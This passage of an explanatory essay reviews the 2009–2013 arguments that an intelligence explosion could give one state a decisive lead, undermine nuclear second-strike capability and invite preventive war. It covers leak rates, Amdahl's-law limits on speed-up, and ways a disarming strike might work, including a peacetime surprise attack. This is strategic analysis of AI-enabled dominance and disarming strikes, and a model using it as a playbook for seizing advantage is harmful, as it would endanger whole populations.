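# Intelligence explosions as a threat to arms control and strategic stability: the arguments of 2009 to 2013

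## What did "intelligence explosion" and "strategic stability" mean to these writers?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that follows once AI systems can do AI research and design their own successors. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first. The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from a statistician's speculations in the 1960s, and "strategic stability" comes from Cold War nuclear strategy. Between 2009 and 2013 a handful of writers, including a law professor, an economist and several people who worked on the risks of AI, asked whether nuclear deterrence would hold if one country's AI systems began to improve themselves, and whether a treaty could stop countries from reaching that point.

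### Machines that design better machines

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, soon leaving people far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control, a condition that quotations of him often omit. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean this as a warning against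 building it.

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument in *The Singularity* (2010), whose title is another name for an intelligence explosion. He defined "AI" as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, as one about as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, AI+ will come soon after, and that if there is AI+, AI++ will come soon after that. Each step is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it, and this qualification matters a good deal for arms control.

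The last step works only if gains in intelligence do not shrink too quickly from one generation of machines to the next. If every generation can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers illustrated how the process might instead fizzle with a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Even after endless generations, intelligence would then be only about 21% above its starting level. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, though he leaned towards the view that the gains would not shrink.

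Faster thinking would also shorten each design cycle. If the first cycle takes two years of machine thinking and each generation thinks twice as fast as the last, the cycles take two years, one year, six months and so on, and all of them fit within four years. Physical limits would eventually stop this speedup.

When Chalmers described the pace of an intelligence explosion, he used "soon after" to mean within decades. He called that conservative and allowed that "within years" would not be unreasonable. The strategic arguments need the fast end of this range, because a rise spread over thirty years would give rivals plenty of time to copy, spy and catch up. Chalmers would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat better than even.

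Chalmers used "defeater" to mean anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters are reasons humanity might choose not to build systems it could build, either because people are disinclined to or because someone prevents them by legal, financial or military means. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, but he was not at all confident that any defeater would occur.

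An arms control treaty for AI would be a motivational defeater that states had agreed on together, but a race between states gives each of them a reason to build the AI even if all of them fear it. In the central text of the period, written in 2011, Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong adopted Chalmers's account of the explosion and then asked whether his defeaters could survive military competition.

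### The nuclear vocabulary

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response so damaging that the attack would not be worth making. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy said the United States would answer any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Americas with full retaliation against the Soviet Union. Such a threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive an attack to carry it out. Strategists therefore care about second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. The United States strengthened its own from 1960 by keeping missile submarines on patrol. A surprise attack might have caught bombers on their runways, but it could not hit submarines that the Soviet navy had not found. The main danger is a disarming strike, an attack that destroys or disables a rival's nuclear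 forces before they can be used.

Strategic stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, because both have a second-strike capability. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 protected it by limiting the two superpowers' missile defences, so that each could stay confident that its retaliation would get through. Shulman and Armstrong wrote of "the stability of nuclear deterrence" and meant much the same thing. They had in mind a balance that holds when one side has a modest technological lead, and they asked whether it would still hold if that lead were large.

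This literature discusses two kinds of first attack, which people often confuse. A state makes a pre-emptive attack when it believes it is about to be attacked. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground and justified the strike by saying that Egypt was about to attack, though historians still argue over whether it was. A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 because it feared that Iraq might build a nuclear bomb years afterwards, though no Iraqi attack was imminent. A state worried about a rival's unfinished AI programme would be in a similar position to Israel in 1981.

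Arms control is broader than disarmament. The think tank CNAS (2022) defines it as agreements between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or employment of certain weapons, or of their features and uses. The INF Treaty of 1987, for example, dealt with production and fielding. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A treaty on AI would have to control research, which Cold War negotiators had much less practice doing.

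Verification means the methods that parties to an agreement use to check each other's compliance. The Cold War's most developed example is START, the strategic arms treaty that the Reagan administration largely negotiated and that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. START limited missiles, bombers and their warheads. Because warheads were difficult to count, the treaty attributed a fixed number to each type of missile or bomber, whatever it actually carried. The heavy Soviet SS-18 counted as ten, so an inspector who counted 50 of them had counted 500 warheads. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control Since the Cold War* (2009) judged that this elaborate scheme had worked and had taught both sides a great deal about on-site inspection. START was due to expire on 5 December 2009 unless it was extended or replaced.

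Inspectors also need to detect cheating before the breakout time has passed. Breakout time is how long a violator needs, from the start of cheating, to reach a position that others can no longer reverse. A state that hides a few extra missiles from a rival with thousands is far from such a position, so slow inspections may be good enough. Whether they would also be good enough for hidden AI research is one of the main points in dispute.

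### The texts, from 1997 to 2013

The combination of advanced AI, unstable deterrence and intrusive inspection is older than the core texts. In 1997 Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, presented *Nanotechnology and International Security* at a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the projected technique of building things atom by atom with machines that could also copy themselves. Gubrud argued that nuclear explosives had produced a "strategic stalemate", and that self-replicating manufacture, or military production run entirely by artificial general intelligence, would upset it. He is only a forerunner of the later writers, because he expected the disruption to come from the sudden mass production of weapons rather than from machines that redesign themselves. But his remedy came back later. He wanted nations to surrender some of the prerogatives of sovereignty "so as to permit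 intrusive verification of arms control agreements", a passage that Tomasik (2013) quoted with approval in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*.

Twelve years later Carl Shulman, who worked on the risks of advanced AI, wrote the first of the core texts, *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). The paper joined an existing debate. Several authors wanted regulation to slow the field down, to leave more time for making intelligent machines safe and broadly beneficial. Various proponents of the singularity hypothesis replied that any such attempt would fail because regulatory jurisdictions compete, and some cited the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation as a precedent. The debate mattered to Shulman because the transformation he described would be so fast that biological humans would have no time for extensive deliberation or supervision once it had begun, so any slowdown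 would presumably have to come first.

One can resist the argument from nuclear failure by disputing either the history or the analogy. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, did fail, but *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that test-ban and non-proliferation regimes eventually followed. Shulman set out to dispute the analogy. In his abstract, he wrote that the paper would discuss considerations that distinguish "sapient software programs" from the historical experience with nuclear weapons. The abstract does not list those considerations or indicate whether, taken together, they make AI easier or harder to control than nuclear weapons. The specific claims about short leads, accidents and hard-to-verify treaties appear in the 2011 text, so it is safer to attribute them to that text.

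Citations also differ on who wrote the 2009 paper. The abstract, which seems more reliable, lists Shulman as the sole author. Tomasik's reference list adds Armstrong, and places the paper at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Bellaterra, Spain, that July. Shulman and Armstrong later wrote together on the same subject, which may explain the added name.

In April 2010 John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, made nearly the reply that Shulman had described. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) asked whether governments should prohibit AI, regulate it heavily or pay for it. He argued mainly against Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had called for "relinquishment", the abandonment of technologies that could lead to strong AI. McGinnis thought this hopeless among competing sovereign states, and cited Iran and North Korea as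 evidence that such agreements fail to control even nuclear arms. He wanted the United States to fund research into AI that would not endanger humans. He was the least worried of these writers and considered the fears about AI exaggerated. When he discussed war, he mostly meant drones and battlefield robots, which he expected to make fighting less destructive.

The text that bears most weight in the whole debate is only an extended abstract. Shulman and Armstrong wrote it for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume of essays and critical commentaries. Shulman gave his affiliation as the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Armstrong gave his as InhibOx, a drug-discovery company. (Chalmers had already thanked Shulman for comments on his own article, so this was a small circle.) Their question was how a race to an intelligence explosion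 would differ from the race to a nuclear one, and they named the following differences:

- A small lead in research might produce a huge military disparity, or what later writers call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.
- The danger of catastrophe would lie in development itself, before anybody used the result as a weapon.
- Inspectors would have no rare radioactive materials to look for, only skilled researchers and compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems.

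Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from nuclear treaties, but would also find it harder to coordinate. They gave reasons for each step of their argument but did not estimate how likely any of it was, and they left a formal model of the race to a full paper.

Chalmers's article had meanwhile drawn 26 responses in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. In his reply, Chalmers kept his definition of the explosion as a rapid increase to superintelligence, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. In one of the 26 responses, published in 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel considered a motivational defeater enforced by a machine. He asked whether humanity should build a global "AI Nanny" that would watch over the world and hold back the singularity until people understood it better.

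James Miller, an associate professor of economics at Smith College with a law degree from Stanford, wrote for a wider public. *Singularity Rising* (Miller 2012), published that October, is about what a great expansion of intelligence would do to the economy and to people's careers and savings. One part of the book covers military rivalry. The economist Robin Hanson complained in his review, *Miller's Singularity Rising*, that Miller discussed several possible paths to superintelligence without saying which he thought likely or when any of them might happen. This limits the book as a strategic argument, since rivals may find some paths much easier to watch than others.

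In October 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, a formal model of how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first, assuming that the first AI would be very powerful. Nick Bostrom was a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Armstrong had by then joined him. Their model seems to descend from the one announced in 2011, since in both the danger depends on how many teams compete and how much speed a team can gain by taking risks. The three writers called it surprising that extra information can make the race more dangerous.

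Brian Tomasik, of the Foundational Research Institute, finished the first version of his essay on 5 December 2013. He asked whether international cooperation would be a good use of charitable money if governments are likely to end up in charge of AI and hostility between them would make them careless. After a friend raised the point, he also worried that talking about an AI arms race might help start one, but he decided on balance that the risk was small. He kept revising the essay until February 2016, adding material from as late as that year and from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, so not every argument in the surviving version dates from 2013.

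## How could a lead of a few months defeat nuclear deterrence?

Shulman and Armstrong did not expect AI weapons to upset the nuclear balance. Drones played a much larger part in warfare by 2011, but a country with slightly worse drones could still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attack. If one country's drone swarms destroyed another's army in a week, the losing side could still threaten the winner's cities, as it could have after losing a tank battle in 1980.

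They thought the danger lay in faster invention. A government might set up an AI version of the Manhattan Project and have advanced AI to itself for a few months or years. It could then start an intelligence explosion and greatly speed up its military research. A rival that began only a few months behind might soon be many generations of technology behind, and would stay there until it had an intelligence explosion of its own. The leader might then be able to disarm its nuclear rivals safely, and perhaps enforce safety rules on them afterwards.

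Shulman and Armstrong claimed that a lead of many generations is much more likely to make disarmament safe than a single new generation is to give a decisive advantage over the last one. That can be true even if both are unlikely. Suppose each generation has an independent 2% chance of including something that makes a disarming strike safe, such as a reliable way of finding submarines. A lead of one generation then gives the leader a 2% chance of having it. A lead of 20 generations raises the chance to about 33%, so the leader would still probably be unable to disarm a rival safely.

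A simple calculation, which is not from the 2011 text, illustrates how the gap grows. Suppose an intelligence explosion makes research k times faster, and the rival's explosion starts L months after the leader's. By then the leader has made k × L months of progress at the old pace, and that is the size of its lead. If L = 6, the lead is 120 months, or ten years, when k = 20, but only nine months when k = 1.5.

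| Rival's delay (L) | k = 1.5 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.5 months | 5 months | 20 months |
| 6 months | 9 months | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 24 months | 3 years | 10 years | 40 years |

If k stays constant, the gap stops growing once the rival's explosion starts, but it does not close. The rival is still six calendar months behind, and at k = 20 the leader makes 20 months of ordinary progress in each of those months. If k keeps rising as the machines improve, the gap continues to widen.

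### What the first five bombs show

To judge whether a government could be months ahead in AI, Shulman and Armstrong looked at the first nuclear tests by the United States (1945), the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still tested its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain took seven years, even though its scientists had formally taken part in the project. If gaps of several years arose despite spying and collaboration, a six-month lead in AI seems a modest assumption.

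But nuclear weapons need rare materials and large specialised plants, which a country can't get by stealing a blueprint. A rival in AI would need only researchers and compute, so the nuclear dates probably overstate how long it would take to catch up. Five countries' experience with one technology is also a small sample. Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* puts the current American lead over China at about seven months and says it could easily reverse. At k = 1.5, a seven-month lead grows to ten and a half months, and at k = 20 it grows to nearly twelve years.

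Russia, by contrast, has a large nuclear arsenal but no significant AI industry, and Pimpale expects its armed forces to rely on freely available models several years behind the best ones. Russia belongs in or below the bottom row of the table, where even a modest speed-up produces a gap of years.

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is awkward evidence for the argument, because the United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raised this in an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, and said that American leaders doubted the public would tolerate a first strike and did not want to start another war. Shulman and Armstrong's implicit answer is that keeping the monopoly by force would have taken a great deal of money and many lives, and they thought an intelligence explosion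 would let the leader secure its position with far less of both. Even if they were right, the leader in an AI race would face rivals that already have hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, whereas the Soviet Union had none before 1949.

A leader would also have to know how far ahead it was. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the Soviet nuclear test on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe the test had happened. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point points out that there will be no equivalent way to detect superintelligence, so neither side may be able to tell when the other's AI has begun to improve itself.

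### Do ideas leak faster than leads grow?

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson, who later reviewed Miller's book, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a small AI project could improve itself fast enough to outrun the rest of the world. Shulman and Miller wrote guest posts. The exchange appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In the 1960s Engelbart's team built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system, and used its own inventions to develop further ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and it never became radically more productive than anyone else. Hanson thought this was because a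 good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

He also listed what determines how far ahead the best competitor finishes. One factor was leaks, because the more competitors can learn about each other's work, the more they copy the best of it and the smaller the winner's lead. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier great innovations mainly because information by then leaked more easily.

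Yudkowsky accepted the factors on the list and added some of his own. He gave the most weight to how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, which he thought explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also expected competitors to share less if they had different values and saw themselves as racing for a Holy Grail. Military rivals fit that description better than Engelbart's fellow scientists did.

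Leaks would also have to be fast. If a rival learned everything the leader knew, but three months late, then at k = 20 those designs would already be five years out of date (k × L) at the old rate of progress. Stealing the AI system itself would help the rival much more, since a copy would let it start its own intelligence explosion at once if it had enough compute.

AI secrets seem to leak easily at present. Pimpale suspects that the leading companies stay close together largely because researchers who move between them take their knowledge along. The Modern War Institute essay contrasts the isolation of the Manhattan Project's scientists with recent progress in AI, much of which has come from openly released models. Hanson's objection is therefore strong against a leading company today. It would be weaker against a government that had taken over its country's AI research and classified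 it, which is the situation Shulman and Armstrong had in mind. They knew the question was open and planned, in their full paper, to weigh the leader's internal growth against the spread of technology.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best-established effect so far is on programming, which takes up much of an AI researcher's time. Pimpale cites measurements by METR, an evaluation organisation, of how long a task AI systems can complete. By 2026 the systems could complete one-hour tasks with 80% accuracy, and the length of task they could manage had been growing exponentially, although he considers the benchmark somewhat saturated. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage forecast that AI would be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. He expected faster-than-human AI to contribute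 significantly to the pace of innovation.

None of this gives a value for k. A system that can finish a longer task does not necessarily make a laboratory's research go faster by the same proportion, because someone still has to choose the problems, wait for the experiments and check the results. Pimpale makes this point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job goes faster by

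k = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Even if AI does its share p of the work instantly, k cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). If AI instantly did a third of the work, k would be 1.5, and if it did four-fifths, k would be 5. To reach k = 20, AI would have to do at least 95% of the work in almost no time.

So AI could help with most of the work in a laboratory and still leave k below 10. Much of the remaining work in AI research is experiments, often training runs on scarce compute, and faster thinking does not by itself make a training run finish sooner. Better ideas might reduce the number or size of the runs, and an intelligence explosion in Chalmers's sense would eventually automate everything that people still do. A k of 20 would then be possible, but today's evidence comes from a much earlier stage and cannot confirm it.

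### From designs to weapons

Even if the leader got ten years ahead in six months, it would have mostly designs at that point. The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of the same collection, gives the example of an AI that works out how to make drone swarms fight brilliantly. Building such swarms would still take factories, production processes and many small decisions, and an army would then have to learn to use them. Fearon expects such lags almost every time. For Winter-Levy, the problem comes down to how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage and how quickly the threatened states adapt. There is a dangerous window if the advantage arrives before those states have adapted.

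Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to break out. If the lead is six months, the rival's own intelligence explosion starts in month 6. The leader's new forces are ready in month 24 at the earliest, by which time the rival has had 18 months of accelerated research. The rival would still be six months late if it had to build the same forces, but it only has to keep some of its missiles usable, which may be far easier.

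Pimpale replies that stronger AI would also let the attacker answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could think of the next. His estimate also does not assume a full intelligence explosion, which might shorten construction time as well as design time. Shulman and Armstrong did not discuss factories, so their argument is incomplete without an assumption about how fast AI can build things.

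Software is the exception, because a cyberweapon needs no factory, and neither does a better program for analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals that a state already collects. Winter-Levy thinks rivals might not notice such an improvement, whereas they would certainly notice a state placing sensors throughout the oceans. If a lead of a few months ever matters on its own, it will probably be through software.

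### What a disarming strike has to achieve

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who had worked on technology competition with China, wrote an article in *Foreign Affairs* on whether AI would end mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. In their later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded on 24 November 2025, they described three ways to remove a rival's second-strike capability: destroy all its weapons, cut the networks that carry the order to fire, or build defences good enough to stop whatever it launches. They thought each would remain very hard. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) considers much the same tasks and concludes that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike a realistic possibility by the mid-2030s.

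Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other underwater. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Pimpale suggests adding satellites that scan the sea with lasers, which at certain frequencies can detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow each submarine once a satellite has found it. Winter-Levy replies that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which have poor endurance, and that defenders can use decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines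 in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy vessel could hunt them.

The attacker also has to find every submarine at the same time, since a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose the defender has eight at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding and sinking each. The chance of sinking all eight is then about 66%, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one survives. Even if the chance for each submarine is 99%, there is still about an 8% chance that at least one survives.

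**Mobile launchers** are large trucks that carry nuclear missiles. Russia and China have them, but the United States does not. Lalwani described crews hiding them under netting and bridges or in tunnels, and moving them in short bursts at night or under cloud. AI is fairly well suited to finding them, because this means recognising patterns in large amounts of imagery, and photographs of the launchers are easy to come by. In most unclassified studies, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so an AI that narrows down the area reduces the number of warheads needed. The defender can respond with decoys, more netting or faster driving, none of which requires advanced AI.

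Pimpale's answer to much of this is to attack without warning in peacetime, when Russia and China normally keep their launchers in garrison and most countries keep only some of their submarines at sea. The attacker would then have to find only a handful of submarines and hit everything else before anyone could respond. This becomes harder as soon as the defender raises its alert level, so the plan works only if the defender suspects nothing while the attacker spends years building what it needs. Pimpale acknowledges that espionage could expose the scheme.

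Command networks carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces. The American network has more than 150 separate systems. Winter-Levy thought cyberattack was the most plausible way for AI to undermine deterrence, and also the most difficult to assess. An attack that blinded a rival for an hour could give the attacker time to complete the strike. But nobody can test the malware on the real network, because a test would look like the start of a war. Some command bunkers also lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit.

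Cutting the network may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same situation. Winter-Levy describes it as automatic, while Pimpale says it passed the authority to launch to officers in a bunker.

An attacker must also stop its rival from launching on warning, which means firing its missiles before the incoming ones land. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A submarine close to the coast could hit even inland targets in about ten minutes by firing on a low, flat path. Leaders would probably need at least 15 minutes to understand what was happening and give an order. Pimpale considers preventing launch on warning the most mature part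 of a first strike and the least dependent on AI.

Missile defence would have to intercept any missiles that survived. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each incoming missile would stop it about 96% of the time, if misses are independent, but would use up all 44 interceptors on eleven missiles. He proposes building thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and putting about 100,000 in orbit. Fearon doubts that even a perfect missile defence would be enough. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could reach a port, and a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into a rival's cities in advance.

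### Where the analysts disagree

Pimpale believes deterrence has survived because a disarming strike costs too much, though physics allows one. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side that builds missiles has the advantage. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by about a factor of ten, because so much of the money goes to engineers, managers and paperwork. If interceptors cost $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defence has the advantage, and a country that has just attacked can protect itself from retaliation.

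Pimpale's own numbers make the case look weaker. Cutting the interceptor's price from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would bring it down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys. Even a tenfold reduction would be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examined, research and development took 28 to 48% of spending and administration another 21 to 22%. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by only a half to two-thirds. To reach a tenth of the original figure, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80%. Pimpale argues that they could fall a long way. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. The tenfold saving depends on most components having a similar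 gap between their price and the cost of their parts.

Money does not solve the problem of testing so readily. A disarming strike has to work the first time, against an enemy that is trying to deceive the attacker, and no country can rehearse all of it. Fearon does not see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the probability that a plan with thousands of uncertain steps and no real trials would work. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further, arguing that combining all the sensor data may be computationally intractable for any machine. Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far. Geist also expects AI to make deception more effective, and Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that he calls such a system a "fog of war machine".

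Strategists have argued for decades over the political question of how many surviving warheads would be too many. Winter-Levy explained that most academics regard a strike that destroys 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons as close to useless, since the remaining 10% would devastate the United States. American policy, however, has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that assumption, AI could matter long before it made a disarming strike perfect. Pimpale adds that very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders less reluctant to attack.

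Winter-Levy and Lalwani are closer to Shulman and Armstrong on a very fast intelligence explosion than their general optimism suggests. They are optimistic mostly because they expect the defender to have time to respond. Lalwani said that a fast explosion "could really change the calculus" of deterrence, although both expected bureaucracy, caution and the laws of physics to slow the leader down even then. Fearon does not concede this, and he explicitly includes superintelligence in his claim. He objects that if we may assume AI can do anything physics allows, no policy can be safe and there is nothing left to discuss. His objection is reasonable for some of the wilder scenarios, but it does not quite answer Shulman and Armstrong, who never specified a disarming weapon and argued only that a long enough lead makes it more likely that one exists.

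They compared the leader's gap with a single generation's gap, and they seem to be right on that point. The further claim, that a lead of months would be enough to disarm a nuclear power, holds only if k is large, leaks are slow and weapons reach the field before the rival can respond. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not strongly support any of these conditions. A lead of several years over a country such as Russia is a more serious possibility because it leaves time to build things.

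States might also react to the prospect of a disarming strike well before anyone could carry one out. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that doubts about second-strike forces could lead a government to diversify its arsenal or adopt launch on warning. Winter-Levy listed some of the defender's precautions that could lead to accidents, such as driving launchers faster on public roads or giving junior officers the authority to fire. Horowitz (2026) finds that, so far, nuclear states seem less likely to build AI into their forces in dangerous ways when they are more confident that they can retaliate.

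## Why might a state attack a rival's AI programme before it finished?

A state that expects a rival's AI to make its nuclear weapons useless has a reason to attack while those weapons still work. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong described a later attack by the other side, in which a leader that has had its intelligence explosion disarms its rivals. James Miller made the explicit case for the state that is behind to strike first, in chapter 5 of *Singularity Rising*. His imagined presidents reason in a way that political scientists had already studied in ordinary wars.

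### Fighting now to avoid a worse peace

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should both do better by settling on terms close to the expected result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gave two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. Each government may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and have a reason to lie about them. Or the two may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, because no higher authority will enforce it. Political scientists call the second a commitment problem, and it can lead to preventive war.

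Suppose a rising state has an even chance of winning a war today and will have a 90% chance next year. It would gladly promise the declining state half of everything for ever in return for peace. But next year it will be able to demand much more, and the declining state will have to give way because fighting would be even worse. The declining state expects this, so it may choose war now, although both states would have preferred the promised split and neither has misunderstood the other. Fearon stressed that the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, and need not expect an attack.

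Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when this happens. Let d be the share of everything at stake that a war would destroy, and Δ the coming increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state fights now when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

In the example Δ is 0.4. If war destroys 20% of what is at stake, fighting now gives the declining state an even chance of the remaining 80%, which is worth 0.40. If the declining state waits, the rising state could expect 0.72 from a war (90% of 80%) and will accept nothing less. That leaves the declining state 0.28, so it fights now. If war destroys 40%, fighting is worth 0.30 and waiting is worth 0.46, so it waits.

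When war destroys half or more of what is at stake, no increase in the rival's chances is large enough to satisfy the condition. This may help to explain why nuclear-armed states tolerate each other's ordinary growth. But the condition assumes that a war next year would be as destructive as a war today, and Shulman and Armstrong expected an intelligence explosion to let the leader secure its position with far less destruction. In the extreme case, the leader would be certain to win next year without any destruction. It could then demand everything, so waiting would be worth almost nothing to the laggard. Fighting now would be worth more even if it destroyed 90% of what was at stake, since an even chance of winning the remaining tenth is worth 0.05. This extension of Powell's calculation is only an illustration, and it treats submission to the leader as no better than annihilation.

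The shift in power also has to be fast. If it took decades, the rising state could give the declining state most of the benefits in the meantime, and the declining state might prefer that to a war. A shift that takes a few months leaves no time for such concessions.

Fearon explained pre-emptive war with the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than face a gunfight. With no sheriff to stop them, neither can trust the other not to shoot. Powell argued that pre-emptive and preventive war work in much the same way, because a state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations for war to AI, and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before any state reaches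 superintelligence.

In Fearon's model, the two states can avoid war in two ways. The rising state can limit its new strength or give some of it away, as European powers sometimes did by allowing their neighbours compensating territorial gains. The declining state would have no need to fight now if it could be sure that it would fight later rather than give in. A state that trusts its second-strike capability has something close to that assurance, so it can wait.

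Fearon did not think preventive motives were usually enough to start a war on their own. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power, and a Russian promise to hold back in the Balkans would have been too hard to enforce to be worth proposing. He thought this fear made Germany much more willing to risk war, but that other causes, such as misjudging who was bluffing, also mattered.

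### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States had a strong motive for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly. American leaders expected the Soviets to build a bomb eventually, and had little reason to trust their promises about what would happen afterwards. In Fearon's terms, the United States was the declining state, even though it was far ahead, because its advantage was going to shrink.

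According to the historian Gian Gentile, the idea of striking first became widespread and influenced American planning after the Second World War. Leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against the American ideal of never striking first. In August 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, gave a speech openly favouring starting a war to secure peace, and the government disowned it.

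The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars realised. In an H-Diplo | ISSF discussion of his work, two of the reviewers, Betts and Dülffer, thought he overstated this.

The United States also had practical reasons not to attack, besides the moral and political doubts that Winter-Levy described. It had few atomic bombs at first, and the Strategic Air Command, set up in 1946 to deliver them, struggled to work out how to use them in a war with the Soviet Union. The American government also expected the first Soviet test to come later than it did, and a government that thinks it has several years left has little reason to start a war immediately.

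Truman's restraint is good evidence that a preventive motive is not enough by itself to cause an attack. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Truman expected the United States to lose its nuclear monopoly, but not that the Soviet Union could disarm it a few months after the first Soviet test. On the other hand, Truman did not have to fear nuclear retaliation.

### The president's orders in *Singularity Rising*

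Miller believed that an obedient "ultra-AI" would give a country control of everything, including the power to shut down its rivals' AI projects, so coming second would be about as bad as losing a war. He illustrated the consequences with a series of imagined orders from an American president to his generals, and later posted several of them in a comment under Tomasik's essay. In these orders, a "seed AI" is the first system able to set off an intelligence explosion.

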